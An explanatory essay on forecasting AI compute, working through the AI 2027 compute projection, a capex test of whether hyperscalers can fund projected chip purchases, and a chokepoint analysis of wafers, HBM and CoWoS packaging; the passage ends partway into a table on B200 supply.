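# The capex test and chokepoint analysis in AI compute forecasting

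## What an AI compute projection claims and how it can be checked

An AI compute projection is an estimate of how much computing power ("compute") the world will have for AI in some future year. Compute here means the combined capacity of AI accelerators (AI chips for short), the processors that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) make up most of that capacity, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) make up much of the rest.

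Forecasters care about this quantity because progress in AI has so far come with very large increases in it. The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI models, chips and data centres. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites a breakdown of the growth in training compute: about 40% came from using more chips, 27% from using better ones and 33% from longer training runs. Training runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, so a forecast of continued growth is mostly a forecast of more and better chips.

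Broader AI forecasts can depend heavily on that claim. In AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, one company reaches superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, supplied the scenario's figures on computing power. He projected the world's total, assigned 15–20% of it to the leading AI company, and set aside 6% of the company's share for running AI researchers. That was enough for about a million copies working at 50 times human thinking speed. If the world total were half as large and all else were equal, the company could run only half as many copies.

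### The H100-equivalent and the gigawatt

Counting chips by the piece would be misleading, since they differ so much in strength. In Epoch AI's sales data an A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020, has about a third of the computing power of an H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has 15% of it, and AMD's MI300X has 132%. Forecasters therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e):

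H100e = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by comparing their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. For example, it counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, as 2.3 million H100e. Dean compares chips by "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000 (Dean uses 15,800). The two methods usually agree because most chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. Dean also leaves out any chip less than about a quarter as good as an H100.

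H100e measure a chip's theoretical peak speed, but running a large model also depends heavily on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. Dean switches to memory bandwidth when he calculates how many AI researchers could run at once. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100e are therefore a reasonable measure of training capacity but a rougher measure of how much work the finished models can do.

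The gigawatt (GW), a billion watts, measures a data centre's capacity, which is how much electricity it can draw. A figure in gigawatts may cover the chips alone, all the computing equipment, or the whole building. An H100 has a rated draw of 700 watts. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre's total capacity is roughly twice the rating of its chips, so each installed H100 takes up about 1.4 kilowatts. Actual consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity in the large sites that Epoch AI tracks.

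Nor does a gigawatt stand for a fixed amount of computing. OpenAI discloses its fleet in gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the same fleet in H100e (the last column is simple division):

| End of year | Power capacity | Compute | H100e per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | about 500,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | about 640,000 |
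| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million H100e | about 920,000 |

Compute grew seventeenfold in two years while power grew nine- or tenfold, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch derived the compute column, which OpenAI did not report, from the power figures by assuming that OpenAI's purchases each year resembled Nvidia's sales, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Converting any gigawatt announcement into chips requires a similar assumption about which chips the data center will use.

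### From wafer to working server

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI chips, using designs from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others. TSMC coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, etches away the material that the pattern leaves uncovered, and repeats the process layer by layer over hundreds of steps. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The result is a leading-edge logic wafer, which carries many copies of the same processor. TSMC's current processes for such wafers are called N5 and N3, for the 5- and 3-nanometre classes. Cutting the wafer produces separate rectangular dies, and testing screens out the defective ones.

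A processor die has little room for the data it works on, so an AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. They stack eight, twelve or sixteen memory chips and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

Packaging joins the processor die to its memory. TSMC's process for this, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the processor and its memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a slab that carries signals between them. An H100 has one processor die with six memory stacks around it, though the common versions use only five.

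The packaged chip then goes onto a circuit board, several boards go into a server along with ordinary processors and networking equipment, and the servers go into racks in a data centre with its own power supply and cooling. All of this costs much more than the chip, and it takes time. In May 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that it took about three months to get from delivery to paid use. By the end of that year, it reported that this took weeks.

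These steps can't substitute for one another. A spare packaging line doesn't help a company that is short of memory, and the whole chain grows, in Epoch AI's phrase, "only as fast as the slowest link".

### The AI 2027 projection

Dean's forecast is a convenient worked example because he sets out its parts year by year. It dates from April 2025, so it is not a current estimate, and Dean describes the public information behind it as scarce and uncertain.

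| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip efficiency (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area produced (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Yearly production (million H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Cumulative stock (million H100e) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Data-centre power (GW) | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

Yearly production is the product of the two rows above it, apart from rounding, so its growth has two sources. Chip efficiency, the computing power per unit of silicon area, rises 1.35-fold a year. Dean took this rate from Epoch's historical trend and compared it with Nvidia's plans. The Rubin chip should have six times the raw speed of an H100 on about 2.4 times the silicon, which is a 2.5-fold efficiency gain over three years, or about 1.35-fold a year. Chip production, the amount of silicon that ends up in AI chips,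 rises 1.65-fold a year. Dean assumed that packaging and HBM capacity would double annually, then divided that growth rate by 1.2 because both were becoming harder to make. Multiplying the two rates gives total growth of about 2.2-fold a year, which Dean gives as 2.25.

The two sources of extra computing need different evidence. A more efficient design gives more computing from the same wafer, without a new factory. Extra silicon needs extra wafers, packaging lines and memory every year. The last column is also slightly circular, because Dean raised efficiency in 2027 from the trend value of 2.2 to 2.4 on the expectation that AI companies would be using AI to design specialised chips by then. At 2.2, the year's production would be 55 million H100e instead of 60 million, so this adjustment has little effect on the projection.

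Production is a flow, the compute the world adds in a year, and the cumulative figure is a stock, all the compute in existence at the end of that year. (Dean's stock is not exactly the running sum of his production. 8.5 plus 11 is 19.5, but he gives 18, a difference that rounding or the retirement of old chips could explain.) Because production more than doubles every year in the projection, the newest chips make up most of the stock, and 60 of the 100 million H100e at the end of 2027 come from 2027 itself. If factories only repeated their 2026 output of 25 million, the stock would end 2027 at 65 million, about a third below the projection but still more than 60% above its 2026 level. The stock can therefore keep growing quickly for some time after production has stopped growing, which makes it a late and weak indicator of a manufacturing slowdown.

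### How much compute exists

No one publishes an official count of AI chips, so Epoch AI builds its estimates from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press. Most of its ranges for particular chips run from about two-thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. An earlier figure of "more than 15 million", from its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, still circulates. Not all of the chips sold were running by the end of 2025. About 16 million H100e were in operation if chips take one quarter to install, or about 12 million if they take two.

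Dean put the stock at 18 million for the same date, which is slightly low if "stock" means chips sold and high if it means chips in use.

The estimates differ more visibly on the flow, the compute added each year. Epoch estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies that about 13 million H100e were added that year, against Dean's 11 million. For 2023, Dean's figure is the higher one, at 2 million H100e for the whole market, while Epoch's quarterly figures for Nvidia and Google add up to about 1.3 million. The two nearly agree on Nvidia, at 1.1 million for Epoch and 1.2 million for Dean. Most of the gap comes from Google's TPUs, to which Dean attributed most of the remaining 0.8 million and for which Epoch counts fewer than 0.2 million. Even estimates of past compute therefore depend partly on modelling, and projections that start from different 2023 figures will show different growth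 rates even if they reach the same figure for 2025.

The evidence for 2026 is better on the pace of growth than on the total. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that chip companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, which matches Dean's figure for the entire world in 2023.

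Satellite images and building permits can partly check the sales figures. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the 86 data centres in its survey held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. For the rest, forecasters have to rely on the sales estimates.

### Two checks on a projection

The first check, the capex test, is whether anyone could pay for the projected compute. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, servers and factories. The test multiplies the number of H100e that a projection adds in a year by the cost of one H100e, installed and running, and compares the result with the money available. Most of that money comes from hyperscalers and their lenders. Hyperscalers are the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Dean's table has AI data-centre spending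 reaching $1 trillion in 2027, enough to make funding a serious question. Goldman Sachs does much the same conversion when it uses Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's revenue to infer the data centres, power and other infrastructure that Nvidia's chips would require.

Chokepoint analysis tests whether the projected chips could be made. A chokepoint is an input that every AI chip needs, that few suppliers make, and that nobody can quickly expand or replace, such as leading-edge logic wafers, CoWoS packaging, HBM or EUV machines. The analysis converts the projected H100e into quantities of each input and compares them with what the suppliers can produce that year. The input that runs out first is the bottleneck. The headroom of each other input is the factor by which AI chip output could grow before AI chips used up the whole supply of that input. If AI chips now use a tenth of an input, its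 headroom is ten. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes this kind of conversion, from chip volumes to memory, packaging and wafers, which Epoch uses partly to check its own sales estimates against what the suppliers could have delivered.

Neither name is standard. Analysts do both calculations under various descriptions, and "capex test" and "chokepoint analysis" are simply descriptive labels for them.

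A projection has to pass both the capex test and the chokepoint analysis, because a trillion dollars will not buy chips that TSMC has no capacity to package, and TSMC will not build packaging lines for customers who cannot pay. Both checks apply to the flow, so someone must finance and manufacture only the 60 million H100e added in 2027, since the other 40 million would already exist. The checks are not independent. Shortages raise prices, so a projected buildout that runs into a chokepoint also becomes more expensive. Money can also add capacity at a chokepoint, given enough lead time, which is the interval between a decision to add capacity and the first output from it. An online model of compute supply for a Stanford course lets the user set a growth rate for each input and then identifies a single bottleneck, though according to its notes, real inputs are coupled and several can limit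 supply at once. It is reasonable to treat manufacturing capacity as fixed over six months but not over five years, because much of the capacity by then will depend on what someone has been willing to pay for.

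## The capex test: what a projection costs and who could pay

The capex test rests on one multiplication:

implied spending = compute added in the year × cost per unit of compute in that year

In practice the test takes four steps.

1. Find the compute added during the year. If a forecast gives only the stock, subtract last year's stock from this year's and add an allowance for old chips that went out of use.
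2. Estimate what one H100e costs in that year, installed and running. This all-in cost covers the chip, its server, the networking, the building, the cooling and the power supply.
3. Multiply the two.
4. Compare the result with the money available.

The last step is the hard one because "money available" can mean several things. The narrowest measure is the capex that companies have already announced, minus their non-AI spending. A looser measure is operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment. Companies can also borrow or sell shares, as long as investors expect AI revenue to repay them. The upper limit is the size of the economy. A projection that fits within announced budgets passes the test easily. If it needs several per cent of world output, it makes sense only if AI is already speeding up economic growth.

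### The AI 2027 figures

Dean prices the 60 million H100e of 2027 at $15,000 each, which comes to $900 billion, not the $1 trillion that he gives for spending. The two differ in every year of his forecast:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute added (million H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Cost per H100e | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Product of the two | $100bn | $200bn | $275bn | $500bn | $900bn |
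| Dean's spending figure | $110bn | $270bn | $400bn | $600bn | $1,000bn |
| Difference | $10bn | $70bn | $125bn | $100bn | $100bn |

Dean's spending figures include cooling, power and other site infrastructure, but his unit cost does not. Although he labels it "total cost of ownership", the unit cost covers only computing hardware such as servers and networking.

That infrastructure allowance looks too small in the later years. Dean projects that data-centre power will grow by 6 GW in 2025 and by 33 GW in 2027, yet the allowance falls from $125 billion to $100 billion, or from about $21 billion to about $3 billion per added gigawatt. Goldman Sachs assumes $15 million per megawatt for data centres and $2,500 per kilowatt for new power supply, which together come to $17.5 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 33 GW would cost about $580 billion. Some of the new chips could go into existing buildings,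 so Goldman leaves out 15% of the required space in 2026 and 30% by 2031. Even with a reduction of that kind, the total for 2027 is about $1.4 trillion, well above the forecast's $1 trillion.

Under Goldman's assumptions, a Rubin chip, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, costs $133,000 in total. The chip and its share of the server cost $80,500, and its 3-kilowatt power draw adds $45,000 for the data centre and $7,500 for power supply. If a Rubin is six times as fast as an H100, as Dean expected, the total is about $22,000 per H100e.

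The same numbers give about $44 billion per gigawatt of chips, and other evidence points to a similar price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts a gigawatt at up to $50 billion, as The Information reports. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the loans behind a large buildout for Anthropic. Investors committed $34.5 billion for a little over 1 GW of Google's TPU systems and about $15.2 billion for 1.43 GW of data-centre capacity, which adds up to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt. (Loans need not cover the full cost, so the true price may be somewhat higher.)

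### How much the falling cost of compute matters

Chips deliver more computing per dollar every year, and the assumed rate has a large effect on the verdict. Starting from Dean's hardware cost of $25,000 in 2025, the hardware bill for the 60 million H100e of 2027 ranges over a factor of two:

| Yearly gain in computing per dollar | Cost per H100e in 2027 | Hardware bill for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25,000 | $1.5 trillion |
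| 1.2-fold | $17,400 | $1.04 trillion |
| 1.3-fold | $14,800 | $890 billion |
| 1.4-fold | $12,800 | $770 billion |

Dean's own row is close to the 1.3-fold case, which also matches Epoch AI's historical rate for AI chips, about 30% a year. In his notes, he expects AI companies to bid against one another for chips in 2027, limiting that year's improvement in computing per dollar to 1.2-fold. But in his table the cost falls from $20,000 to $15,000, a 1.33-fold gain. At 1.2-fold, the cost would be $16,700 and the hardware alone would come to $1 trillion.

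Unit cost also depends on who is buying. Dean estimates that in 2024 Microsoft paid $39,000 per H100e and Google paid $22,000. Microsoft bought almost entirely from Nvidia, whereas Google designs its own TPUs and avoids Nvidia's profit margin. A general move towards in-house chips would therefore lower the average cost without any advance in technology.

For projections over several years, it's easier to work with growth rates. The factor by which spending must grow each year is the growth factor of yearly compute additions divided by that of compute per dollar. If yearly additions grow 2.5-fold each year and compute per dollar improves 1.3-fold, spending must rise about 1.9-fold every year.

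### The money in 2026 and 2027

Hyperscaler capex was $416 billion in 2025, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. After the October 2026 results, the analyst Charles Fitzgerald put the four largest hyperscalers' combined capex plans for the year at $720–740 billion, about 75% more than the 2025 total (*Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). The last column in the table below shows free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex. Those figures come from the Financial Times, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*.

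| | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October | Third-quarter capex | Third-quarter free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $78.7bn | −$33.5bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn |
| Microsoft | over $140bn (estimate) | $170bn | $45.2bn | +$18.6bn |

The companies have not yet given capex figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. A figure of $300 billion for Alphabet has circulated, but CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* attributes it to an investor and notes that executives gave no number.

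Outside estimates for 2027 cluster a little above $1 trillion. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion is likely for the four companies together, and Vanguard reports a consensus of about $1.1 trillion for hyperscalers. Bank of America expects $1.163 trillion, according to *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, on the Italian news site LaC News24. The highest estimate, about $1.3 trillion for five companies, comes from Colette Kress of Nvidia, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, an article on the investor site aktiencheck.de. These companies are Nvidia's customers, so she has an obvious interest in high expectations, but she also sees their orders.

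These budgets can test a newer projection than Dean's. In the table below, additions start at the 13 million H100e added in 2025 and keep growing at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, and each H100e costs $22,000 in 2026.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute added (million H100e) | 33 | 81 | 203 |
| Bill if unit cost stays at $22,000 | $0.7tn | $1.8tn | $4.5tn |
| Bill if computing per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year | $0.7tn | $1.4tn | $2.6tn |
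| Hyperscaler capex (consensus) | $0.8tn | $1.1tn | $1.2tn |

The trend passes the capex test in 2026, although the estimated cost for that year is probably low, because Dean expected Rubin chips to enter mass production only late in the year. Hyperscalers also aren't the only buyers. In its third quarter, Nvidia earned $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue from hyperscalers and the rest from smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua.

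With those other buyers, 2.5-fold growth is affordable in 2027 if costs keep falling. In 2028, it would cost more than twice the expected hyperscaler budget even with falling costs. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* estimates a similar cost for all AI infrastructure that year, $1.2 trillion. On current expectations, there would not be enough money to sustain 2.5-fold growth in 2028.

Expectations of this kind can be badly wrong, though. Wall Street's consensus for 2026 capex rose from about $485 billion in January of that year to about $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow*. A projection should not fail the test only because it exceeds next year's consensus by half.

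GDP is a steadier benchmark. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to reach 1.3% of world GDP in 2027 and 1.4% in 2028. For the United States, it expects 2.5% and 2.8% of GDP, within the 2–5% range where it says earlier investment booms peaked. A bill of $2.6 trillion would be about 2.5% of world GDP. If all of it were spent in the United States, it would be nearly 8% of US GDP, a larger share than in any of those booms.

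### When capital spending overtakes cash flow

Hyperscalers paid for the early years of the buildout out of their own earnings. Epoch AI examined how long that could last for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. It used SEC filings to total the five companies' operating cash flow and cash capex for each quarter, then fitted an exponential curve to each series from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Cash flow was growing about 23% a year and capex about 70%. If both trends continue, from around the third quarter of 2026 the five companies together would spend more on equipment and buildings than their operations generate in cash.

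The exact quarter of the crossing is uncertain. Starting the cash-flow curve earlier puts it anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026, and adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter, because Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year. Epoch AI left out finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, because a company pays little cash when it signs one.

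The third-quarter results fit the trend, with the four companies in the table above spending about $26 billion more than their operations brought in. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 and Meta's in the third, sooner than Epoch AI's trend curves implied (early 2027 for Alphabet and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta). A single quarter can exaggerate the trend, and a European Commission fine and a build-up of TPU systems that Alphabet intends to sell also reduced its cash flow. Over the preceding twelve months the four companies still had $62 billion of free cash flow by Fitzgerald's count, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

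The companies remain profitable at the crossing point, so reaching it does not cause a crisis. They pay for a server upfront but deduct its cost from profit over its working life. Alphabet puts about 65% of its technical investment into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and 35% into data centres, which last between seven and forty. Assuming a twenty-year life for the data centres, $1 trillion of spending reduces profit by only about $125 billion in its first full year. If the companies kept spending $1 trillion a year, the yearly charge would reach about $750 billion after six years.

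When capex exceeds cash flow, a company has to cover the difference with money from savings, lenders or shareholders. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's third-quarter capex was 121% of its operating cash flow and that the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Oracle's capex rose from 47% of its operating cash flow in fiscal 2022 to 174% in fiscal 2026, according to the Israeli business paper Calcalist. Oracle planned to raise $45–50 billion in debt and equity, while its shares had lost 36% of their value over the year. A company can evidently spend well beyond its cash flow, though its investors may disapprove.

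The bond market has so far supplied what the hyperscalers wanted. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $121 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Bank of America figures in Scenarica's *The Crossover*. They issued $218 billion in the first nine months of 2026, LaC News24 reports. Bank of America's estimate for 2027 includes a cash shortfall of $163 billion, which is less than the amount they issued in those nine months.

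Bank of America's figures imply that the hyperscalers will have about $1 trillion of operating cash flow in 2027. If that grew 23% in 2028 and they had to pay that year's whole $2.6 trillion bill themselves, they would need to raise about $1.4 trillion from outside.

### How long funding can keep growing

The case for a slowdown between about 2028 and 2030 starts from the cost of the largest system that one company uses to train a model. In 2024 such a system had about 100,000 H100s and cost $4–5 billion. The site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI planned to use in 2026 was to hold 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips and cost $22–28 billion. This is an increase of about 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would reach roughly $140 billion in 2028, which a very rich company might just manage, and $770 billion in 2030, which no company could justify unless AI had become an enormous commercial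 success.

The argument holds even if spending only levels off. The computing power of training systems has been growing about 3.5-fold a year, partly because companies spent more and partly because each dollar bought about 1.4 times as much computing as the year before. Without growth in spending, only the 1.4-fold gain remains. Training systems were on course to grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

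Lower chip prices would delay this only a little. Suppose profit margins made up 60% of the cost of a training system, which is a generous guess, and competition removed them entirely. The same money would then buy 2.5 times as much computing. That one-time gain equals less than three years of ordinary improvement.

Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion from the industry's total spending. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown their compute faster than the industry as a whole, which is possible while their combined share is modest, perhaps 15–20% at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will hold about 80% of it within five years. After that they can grow no faster than the industry, and quadrupling each year would require capex to more than double annually from a base of about $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts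 to accelerate economic growth dramatically. It does not expect progress to stop, since even flat spending would add to the stock of compute for years.

The counterargument is that AI revenue is also growing very quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Epoch AI also found that investors arranged much of the nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's buildout in early 2026, before its revenue surged.

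The lenders were relying on Anthropic's lease payments and, for most of the debt, on Broadcom's backing. A company set up for the purpose borrows the $34.5 billion, buys the TPU systems, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, has agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The interest rate is 5.75% on most of this protected debt and 8.5% on the remaining $4.5 billion, which has no such protection and is repaid last. Google gives similar support for the data centres in case Fluidstack, which rents them on Anthropic's behalf, fails to pay the rent.

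Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, and for 2026 and 2027 that seems right. The evidence is weaker for later years. For most of the TPU debt, investors relied on the financial strength of Broadcom and Google, and only $4.5 billion depended directly on Anthropic and the resale value of its hardware. Broadcom and its partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 GW by 2028. At the first deal's price, that would require up to $700 billion of debt, and it is far from clear that a supplier could guarantee most of it.

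Some buyers may also run short of money long before others. The Information describes capital, rather than compute, as the main bottleneck of the buildout in an article introducing a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These smaller cloud companies have to raise most of what they spend, so their experience is weak evidence about Microsoft, which still had $18.6 billion of free cash flow in a quarter of record industry spending.

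The dispute is about how large the market for AI will be. If AI remains a useful product for everyone, like search and social media, the winning companies might each earn something like $100 billion a year. If it can do a good part of the work people are now paid to do, the relevant market is a share of the world's wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars. Even a steady $1 trillion of capex a year would eventually need some $750 billion of yearly income to cover depreciation, before electricity, staff and interest. The latest annualised revenues that Epoch AI gives for Anthropic and OpenAI, from May and February 2026, add up to a little over $70 billion. Hyperscalers also earn money from AI in advertising and other cloud services, so the true gap is smaller than tenfold, but still wide. Revenue that grows fivefold in five months could close it quickly, but there is no good way to know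 how long such growth will last.

Wall Street seems to expect hyperscaler capex to level off, with the consensus that Vanguard reports staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Oracle says it expects its own capex to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and fall in 2029, when it plans to pay for growth without outside money, according to *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. If capex does level off, total compute will keep growing after 2027, but yearly additions will grow only as fast as compute per dollar improves.

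### Where the test misleads

Most errors in the capex test make a projection look more affordable than it is. A clear failure is therefore more informative than a narrow pass, provided the analyst has counted all the buyers.

Timing is one source of error, because part of a year's capex pays for land, buildings and power equipment that will hold chips only in later years, and even chips take a quarter or two to install. When spending grows 75% a year, if new compute came online a full year after companies paid for it, the budget behind it would be only 57% of the current year's. Headline commitments extend further into the future. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026 and another $152 billion in leases and other obligations that had not yet begun, and none of this is spending for 2026. Lenders will likewise release the $34.5 billion for Anthropic's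 TPU systems in about sixteen stages as the racks arrive.

The mix of spending can change quickly too. Microsoft's capex rose about 30% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the share going to short-lived assets, mainly processors, rose from 50% to 75%, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！*. Spending on those assets nearly doubled, so an analyst looking only at total capex would have missed most of the increase in chips.

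Much of hyperscaler capex is unrelated to AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery, and AWS, its cloud business, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter. Dean estimated that AI servers made up 33% of capex at Amazon in 2024, 42% at Google, 50% at Meta and 55% at Microsoft. He expected all four shares to rise in 2025, to between 48% and 70%. Some of the remaining capex paid for buildings to house those servers, so AI's total share was higher, but the companies don't publish it.

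National statistics allow a rougher separation of AI from other computing investment. Epoch AI extended the 2015–2022 trend in US spending on computers, attributed everything above it to AI, then added data-centre construction and networking equipment. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) used this method to estimate that AI infrastructure was about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, roughly half of all investment in computing infrastructure. The method counts any other above-trend growth in computer purchases as AI spending, and it misses AI servers that replaced ordinary ones within the old trend.

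Leasing makes it easy to count the same dollars twice. When a smaller cloud company such as CoreWeave buys chips and leases them to Microsoft, the purchase appears in CoreWeave's capex. If the contract counts as a finance lease, the same chips also appear in Microsoft's. These leases are large enough to affect Microsoft's reported total. It reported capex of $45.2 billion for the third quarter instead of the planned $50 billion, which it attributed to late deliveries by outside suppliers of computing capacity. Rent can also lead to double counting. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for capacity in xAI's Colossus data centres, and adding that to what xAI spent on building them would count the same computers twice. A forecaster can avoid this by counting each chip only once, under either its buyer or its user.

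Accounting choices alone can change the total. For the four companies in the third quarter of 2026, Fitzgerald counted $210 billion, the Financial Times $207 billion and aktiencheck.de about $203 billion. The sources differ most on Microsoft, at $45.2 billion with finance leases and $39.4 billion in the lowest count, which appears to leave them out. The difference matters little for one quarter, but an analyst who takes one year from one source and the next year from another can get a growth rate that is wrong by several percentage points.

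Finally, the test treats the unit cost as given, although shortages raise it. GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes to tight supply. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that the cost of leading GPUs per unit of computing has fallen over the years, but that high-bandwidth memory is becoming a binding constraint as models grow. Microsoft expects higher memory and storage prices to add to its capex in the first half of 2027. If shortages raised the all-in cost by 20%, a budget of $1 trillion would buy 17% less compute, and spending figures alone would not show the drop. An analyst therefore needs to know whether suppliers can make enough chips before settling on a unit cost.

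## Chokepoint analysis: finding the input that runs out first

Each AI chip needs its inputs in nearly fixed proportions. Nvidia's B200, for example, has two processor dies and 192 gigabytes (GB) of HBM. Economists call this a Leontief production function. Under it, the scarcest input alone sets the output:

chips per year = the smallest, across all inputs, of (capacity × share available to AI × yield ÷ amount needed per chip)

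- Capacity is the total quantity of an input that the world's suppliers can make in a year, such as wafers or gigabytes of memory.
- The share available to AI is the part of that capacity that AI chip designers can get. Phone and computer makers also buy leading-edge wafers, so this share can be well below 100%.
- Yield is the fraction of the input that ends up in working chips, since some dies are defective and some packages fail.
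- The amount needed per chip is what one finished chip contains, before any losses.

The bottleneck is the input whose supply is enough for the fewest chips. One more unit of it allows more chips to be made, while one more unit of any other input only adds to unused inventory.

### One chip worked through three inputs

Epoch AI publishes enough detail on the B200 to apply the rule to it. Each of the chip's two dies covers about 800 square millimetres, so a 300 mm wafer has room for about 62 dies, allowing for 3 mm lost at the edge. If 60% of the dies work (Epoch's central estimate, in a range of 40–70%), a wafer yields about 37 good dies, enough for 18.6 chips. Some chips then fail in packaging, and their dies and memory are lost. Epoch puts the packaging yield between 65% and 95%. At 80%, one wafer yields about 15 working B200s.

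The packaging estimate is based on how many packages fit on a wafer. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), a teardown of the chip, shows eight HBM stacks beside the two dies. If each stack measures 11 by 11 mm, the standard size that Epoch assumes, the dies and stacks fit in a square of about 54 mm, and a packaging wafer has room for about 16 such squares. At 80% yield, that leaves about 13 working chips. Prices are consistent with this estimate. The B200 uses CoWoS-L, a newer version of CoWoS that connects the dies through small silicon bridges. Epoch prices a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000, or about $1,060 per package before losses. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives $1,100, a figure Epoch derived separately from TSMC's packaging revenue.

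With one package in five failing, each working B200 uses up 240 GB of memory, which costs $3,600 at $15 per GB.

The table below divides Epoch's estimates of 2025 supply by these amounts, as if the whole industry had made only this chip. The last column does the same for the B300, which has 288 GB of memory, assuming the same dies, package size and memory price.

| Input | World supply in 2025 | Used up per working B200 | Most B200s possible | Most B300s possible |
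|---|---|---|---|---|
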